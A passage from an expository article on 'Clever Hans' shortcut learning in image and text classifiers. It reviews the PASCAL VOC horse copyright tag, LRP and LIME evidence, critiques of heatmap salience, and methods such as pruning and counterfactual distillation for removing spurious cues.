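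This is much stronger evidence than the edited horse photographs, because it covers thousands of images and compares several kinds of edit. The noise result is the least informative, since noise might lower the score for any class. The padding result is harder to explain in another way, because plain padding made pictures without aeroplanes score higher for "aeroplane". But these are average changes in score, and Montavon and his coauthors did not report how many decisions changed. They warned that the DNN might raise many false alarms if used with a camera that watches the sky, which is plausible but untested.

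In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that DNNs base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Later that year, in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues wrote more cautiously that context did not seem important to the DNN for classes such as aeroplane, because most of the relevance lay inside the bounding box. The border finding shows that the general claim is wrong even for aeroplanes, the class that seemed to support it best. It also counts against the 2016 suggestion that deep networks favour natural image features over low-level ones such as copyright text, since a plain strip of padding is a very low-level feature.

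The DNN did not rely mainly on the border, however. When the authors replaced the padding with noise, the centre of the heatmap stayed almost the same. They also cited the low outside-inside relevance ratio as evidence that the border was a regular but not dominant cue. That argument works only if they included the padding in the ratio, because a ratio computed over the original photograph alone would not measure the border's relevance.

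### From "artefactual features" to Clever Hans

In the conference paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues discussed the copyright tag under the heading "Artefactual features", a term they had already used in the December 2015 preprint. The name "Clever Hans" does not appear in the conference paper, but in 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues called the FV classifier's reliance on the tag "a clear case of 'Clever Hans' behavior".

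*Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* uses the term "horse" in a similar way, quoting a researcher named Sturm, who defines it as a system that appears to solve a problem but actually does not. This definition covers more than image classifiers and doesn't depend on heatmaps.

In *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), TU Berlin's press release for the 2019 paper, Müller said it was "quite conceivable" that as many as half of the AI systems in use rely on Clever Hans strategies. This was a guess, since the paper examined two image classifiers and some game-playing networks, which is no basis for estimating how common such strategies are.

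The name spread quickly. Hernández-Orallo published a commentary titled *Gazing into Clever Hans machines* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the same year (2019). By 2026, the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* had applied the name to many kinds of shortcuts, including watermarks in photographs, hospital identifiers in medical images, and prompt patterns in language models.

Retellings of the horse case tend to simplify it. A 2025 article on BIFOLD's website described it as a well-known case in which a classifier learned to detect horses by spotting a watermark instead of recognising the animals. The article mentions only in a caption that about four fifths of the horse images have no watermark.

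### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

Another well-known example from 2016 is a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues cited it as similar to the horse case, without mentioning that its makers had built in the bias on purpose.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

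To test whether people would notice the problem, they showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that approximates the classifier's behavior around a single image with a simple linear model. After that, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

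Because Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the cue, they could check whether the explanations helped people find it. This makes the husky experiment better evidence than the horse case that explanations help people recognise such a problem. The horse case shows that one can arise by accident in a dataset that researchers trusted. Nobody had planted the copyright tag, which remained for almost a decade in a widely used public benchmark, and the people who found it were not looking for it.

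A less famous experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is closer to the horse case. They trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a public collection of online discussions. The posts contain headers and author names that reveal the category but don't help classify text from other sources. The classifier scored 94.0% on the collection's test posts but only 57.3% on a new set of religious and atheist websites, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers removed many of the misleading features and retrained the classifier, its score fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the websites.

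Those figures measure how much the misleading cues inflated the benchmark score. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported no such test on horse photographs from another collection, so it is unclear how well the FV classifier, which had an AP of 80% for horses on PASCAL VOC, would do on other images.

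## Later experiments on finding and removing such strategies

The heatmap evidence in the horse case rests on the assumption that a highlighted area reflects something the classifier has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with watermarks and found evidence against it.

### The salience objection

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top, so the watermark helped to predict the animal. In the second, half the photographs of each animal had the watermark, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks, a standard kind of DNN for images, on each version.

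To score the networks they used AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph. Guessing gives 50%. The averages, in percent, were:

| Training photographs | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Test: half of each marked | Test: none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each marked | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
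| None marked | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row clearly used the watermark, since their score fell from 92.3% to 79.0% once it no longer predicted the animal. Those in the second row did about equally well on all three tests.

The researchers then made heatmaps of every test photograph with and without the watermark, using five methods that included the epsilon and alpha-beta rules of LRP. For each heatmap they calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area,

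$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i\in\mathcal W}a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the absolute importance of pixel $i$, $\mathcal W$ is the set of $D_w$ pixels that the watermark covers, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, so at a value of 2 it gets about 24% of all the importance.

This value was around 2 for marked photographs and around 1 for unmarked ones, regardless of the training or the method. If heatmaps mainly reflected what a network had learned, it should have been much higher for the networks that relied on the watermark. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps for networks trained without any watermarks gave the watermark the most importance,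 and a simple edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced similar maps.

Clark and colleagues concluded that heatmaps mostly follow salience (how much a structure stands out by brightness or sharp edges), regardless of what the classifier has learned. To separate brightness from edges, they repeated the experiment with an inverted colour code, in which 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks did about as well, but with LRP's epsilon rule, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered.

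The rule partly causes this because it divides relevance in proportion to each input's value times its weight. A pixel with a value near 0 therefore gets almost no relevance, however strongly the network responds to white. The alpha-beta rule uses the same products but still highlighted the watermark, so brightness can't be the whole explanation.

A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to lightness in lighter pictures, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

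The 3% figure understates the effect of training because it is calculated from marked and unmarked photographs together, and the large difference between those groups accounts for most of the variation. Suppose unmarked photographs had a value of 1 for both kinds of network, while marked ones had a value of 2 for the balanced network and 2.2 for the one that relied on the watermark. Training would account for all of the difference between the two marked values, but less than 1% of the variation among all four values.

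Some of the importance assigned to the watermark was probably accurate, too. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8% on unmarked photographs and 87.1% when half were marked, so the watermark did affect their output.

Watermarks barely changed how well the balanced networks ranked the photographs, but the heatmaps still gave the marked area about twice the average importance. Clark and colleagues discuss the possibility that a network uses an uninformative mark to subtract it from the animal underneath. The heatmap would then be right that the network uses the mark, but it would be wrong to call this a Clever Hans strategy. With most of the methods, a person would have had trouble telling the flawed networks from the sound ones by their heatmaps.

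### Consequences for the horse case

The copyright tag is small lettering with sharp edges, and SIFT descriptors record changes in brightness, so the tag might have stood out in the FV heatmaps even if the classifier made little use of it. The same doubt applies to the SpRAy groups, because heatmaps that highlight the same corner will form a group whether or not the classifier relies on what is there.

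The evidence from the edited photographs doesn't depend on heatmaps. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag, the Fisher vector classifier missed the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier detected a horse. Clark and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to show that their own networks relied on the watermark. They changed where the mark appeared and measured how the output changed.

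The DNN's heatmaps gave the same tag little relevance, which also counts somewhat against a pure salience explanation. But the DNN received a smaller, cropped picture in which the tag was harder to see, and its heatmaps used a different LRP rule.

There are also reasons to doubt that the 2026 result carries over to Fisher vectors. The original FV classifier separated horses from everything else, but Clark and colleagues describe the task as horse against car. The FV heatmaps came from the epsilon rule with $\epsilon$ set to 100, while the 2026 study used a software package's default for that rule, although Clark and colleagues write that they used the LRP parameters behind the original finding.

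The 2026 study also used the absolute value of the importance. If one half of a mark has a relevance of 5 and the other half −5, the two cancel in the score but count as 10 in the study's measure. The LRP heatmaps of the horse photographs showed evidence for the class separately from evidence against it.

These are inferences from the two designs. Someone would have to train Fisher vector classifiers in the same three settings to find out how much salience shaped the FV heatmaps.

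Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues raised similar doubts before the 2026 study, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added a hospital tag, stripes or background blur to X-rays and dog photographs, and compared networks that relied on these cues with networks that did not. They tested four heatmap methods, though not LRP. The methods could reveal a visible tag to someone who already suspected it, but they also produced false alarms for networks that did not use it.

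In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the explanations they tried helped people who had not been told about the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to some explanations and proposes a way to compare them when the cue is unknown.

### Unsupervised and foundation models

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Clever Hans strategies also arise in unsupervised learning, where a model learns without labels for a particular task. Many foundation models, the large pretrained models on which others build, are trained this way. As part of this work, they compared networks of the same architecture on the same pictures, which is a fairer comparison than the one between the FV classifier and the DNN. Montavon was one of the two corresponding authors, and the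 journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation. Two images count as similar if multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a high total. To explain a similarity, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides it among pairs of pixels, one from each image:

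$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, and $\otimes$ multiplies the relevance of every pixel in one image by that of every pixel in the other.

For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced the similarity in CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned pictures from the internet, to a text logo in the lower left corner. For two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, it highlighted the trucks. The researchers then built a classifier for eight kinds of truck on top of each model and added a logo to every test picture. Accuracy, in percent:

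| Model | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 |

The effects of the edits match the heatmaps, since only the model whose heatmap highlighted the logo lost much accuracy. All the models were versions of the ResNet50 architecture, and the logo was equally salient for each. These results are better evidence than the original horse comparison that LRP can reflect differences in what models have learned, although the heatmaps shown come from a single pair of trucks.

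SimCLR and BarlowTwins had a different weakness, basing the similarity between photographs of fish on the people holding the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins.

The medical example is more alarming but has less data behind it. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in ten of the only 25 COVID-negative test images (40%) from one of its two data sources. BiLRP indicated that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays by the text printed on them.

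They also tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless examples. Using LRP, they found that the detector relied partly on fine pixel noise. When they switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which removes that noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the photographs beforehand almost entirely prevented the loss in performance.

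Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that such effects are widespread and come more from the learning method than from the data. They found the effects in several quite different systems, but tested too few to establish how common they are. The truck comparison also can't separate the influence of the training data from that of the learning method, because CLIP differed from the other models in both.

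In BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, Montavon calls it "essential to re-examine the unsupervised learning paradigm" so that foundation models don't pass flawed prediction strategies on to the systems built on them.

### Pruning strategies in advance

A company that downloads a foundation model usually can't inspect its training data. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) illustrates the problem with the horse tag. If someone else trained a classifier on tagged horse photographs and the user has only untagged ones, every heatmap the user makes will look fine, but the classifier may later label a tagged photograph of a cat "horse".

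Their solution is to weaken whatever the user's own data does not activate. Let $a$ be the activation of a neuron, $w_{\text{old}}$ the weight on one of its outgoing connections, and $\mathbb E$ the average over the user's images. In the simplest version of the method, one looks for a new weight $w$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E[a^2]\,(w-w_{\text{old}})^2+\lambda w^2 .$$

The first term keeps the neuron's contribution close to what it was on the user's images, and the second penalises any remaining sensitivity. Setting the derivative to zero gives

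$$w=\frac{\mathbb E[a^2]}{\mathbb E[a^2]+\lambda}\,w_{\text{old}} .$$

With $\lambda=1$, a neuron whose average squared activation is 4 keeps 80% of its weight, while one with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. A neuron that responds only to copyright tags would therefore lose almost all its weight. Since one neuron often serves several purposes, a refined version called PCA-EGEM applies the same formula to combinations of neurons that tend to vary together.

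Linhardt and colleagues gave each method up to 700 clean images per class and then pasted the misleading cue onto every test image. On handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy and the pruned one almost none. PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy by more than 10 points on altered photographs of skin lesions, where the cue was a coloured patch, but it did not fully remove the effect. No method helped on images of mountain bikes, where the cue was a grey frame around the picture.

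The clearest result came from film reviews, where the researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews in the training set. When they added it to every test review, the original model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The pruned model scored 90.1% on normal reviews and 88.8% on reviews with the added sentence. The effect did not develop without the word "unrefined", which the model splits into pieces, including "fine".

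The salience objection is weak here, because the pruning formula uses activations rather than heatmaps and the tests measure accuracy on edited data. The main weakness is that the formula treats a useful feature that happens to be rare in the user's images the same way as a misleading cue. In a test on finding blond people in celebrity portraits, the pruned model found more blond men than before but fewer blond people in hats or blurry pictures. The user also has to choose $\lambda$ without being able to measure the benefit. As a rule of thumb, Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1% to 5% in accuracy on clean data.

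### Generated counterexamples

Another option is to create the missing images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues, with Montavon as last author, developed a method for this called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). A generative model changes a photograph as little as possible until the classifier changes its decision. A "teacher", which can be a person, then judges whether the class has really changed.

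Suppose a classifier meant to recognise smiles has learned to use a copyright tag instead. Given a picture of a serious face, the generator may change only the tag, which switches the classifier's output to "smiling". The teacher rejects this because the face is still serious. The altered picture then goes into the training data with the label "serious", and the classifier trains again.

Bender and colleagues pasted a copyright tag into the corner of celebrity portraits and made it more or less opaque depending on whether the person was smiling, with a correlation of 0.96. They scored classifiers by average accuracy across four groups (each class with and without the misleading cue). A classifier that uses only the tag is right in two groups and wrong in the other two, which gives 50%. The original classifier scored 51.3%, so it relied almost entirely on the tag. CFKD raised the score to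 79.6%, while the best competing method reached 68.7%.

CFKD also came first on three of the other four datasets. On the fourth, which involved detecting cancer in tissue images, it scored 78.7% and a competing method scored 81.3%. Some competing methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. These labels were fully accurate, which makes CFKD's results more impressive.

In most of the experiments, however, CFKD had the advantage of a teacher that was itself a network, trained on data without the misleading correlation. Anyone who has such a network has little need to repair the first one. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher, with good results, but only on synthetic pictures of squares and with a weaker correlation. CFKD also depends heavily on the generator. With one alternative generator, it did just as well on smiles (79.4%) but brought no improvement on the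 tissue images.

Delzer and Bender's later comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), also favoured CFKD, which was the most consistently effective of the correction methods they tested on small, strongly biased datasets. Delzer and Bender had both worked on CFKD, so this is not independent confirmation. They also report that SpRAy, which they used to identify images containing the cue, struggled with complex features and when very few images broke the pattern.

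### Montavon's recent statements

Montavon has become fairly optimistic about newer networks. The slides for *Uncovering Input-Target Associations with Explainable AI* (Montavon, 2025), a talk given in Paris on October 22, 2025, contrast simple models from before 2012, which had limited data and used "weak correlates", with later complex models that use big data and "strong correlates". The first evidence they present for this contrast is the 2016 horse comparison. Montavon writes on the summary slide that recent deep networks "provide evidence for increased focus on causal features", and that many misleading correlations can be avoided with enough data, powerful models and correction methods.

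The horse comparison is weak support for that trend, because the two classifiers differed in training data and image size as well as age, and the tag also had high relevance for a later deep network. In the CFKD paper, from the same month, Bender, Montavon and their coauthors are also more cautious, writing that neither larger scale nor self-supervised training "inherently solves the problem".

On the tissue images, a network trained from scratch averaged 55.3% over the four groups, while a classifier built on UNI, a foundation model for such images, averaged 70.6%. Correcting the UNI-based classifier with CFKD raised the average further, to 75.2%.

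A feature can be a strong correlate without being causal. In the abstract of *Uncovering Input-Target Associations with Explainable AI*, a talk at the MDC, a medical research centre in Berlin, Montavon writes that explainable AI combined with a powerful model can "filter out weak correlates in the data". That would not necessarily remove a cue like the copyright tag, which appeared in only a fifth of the horse photographs but strongly indicated a horse when present.
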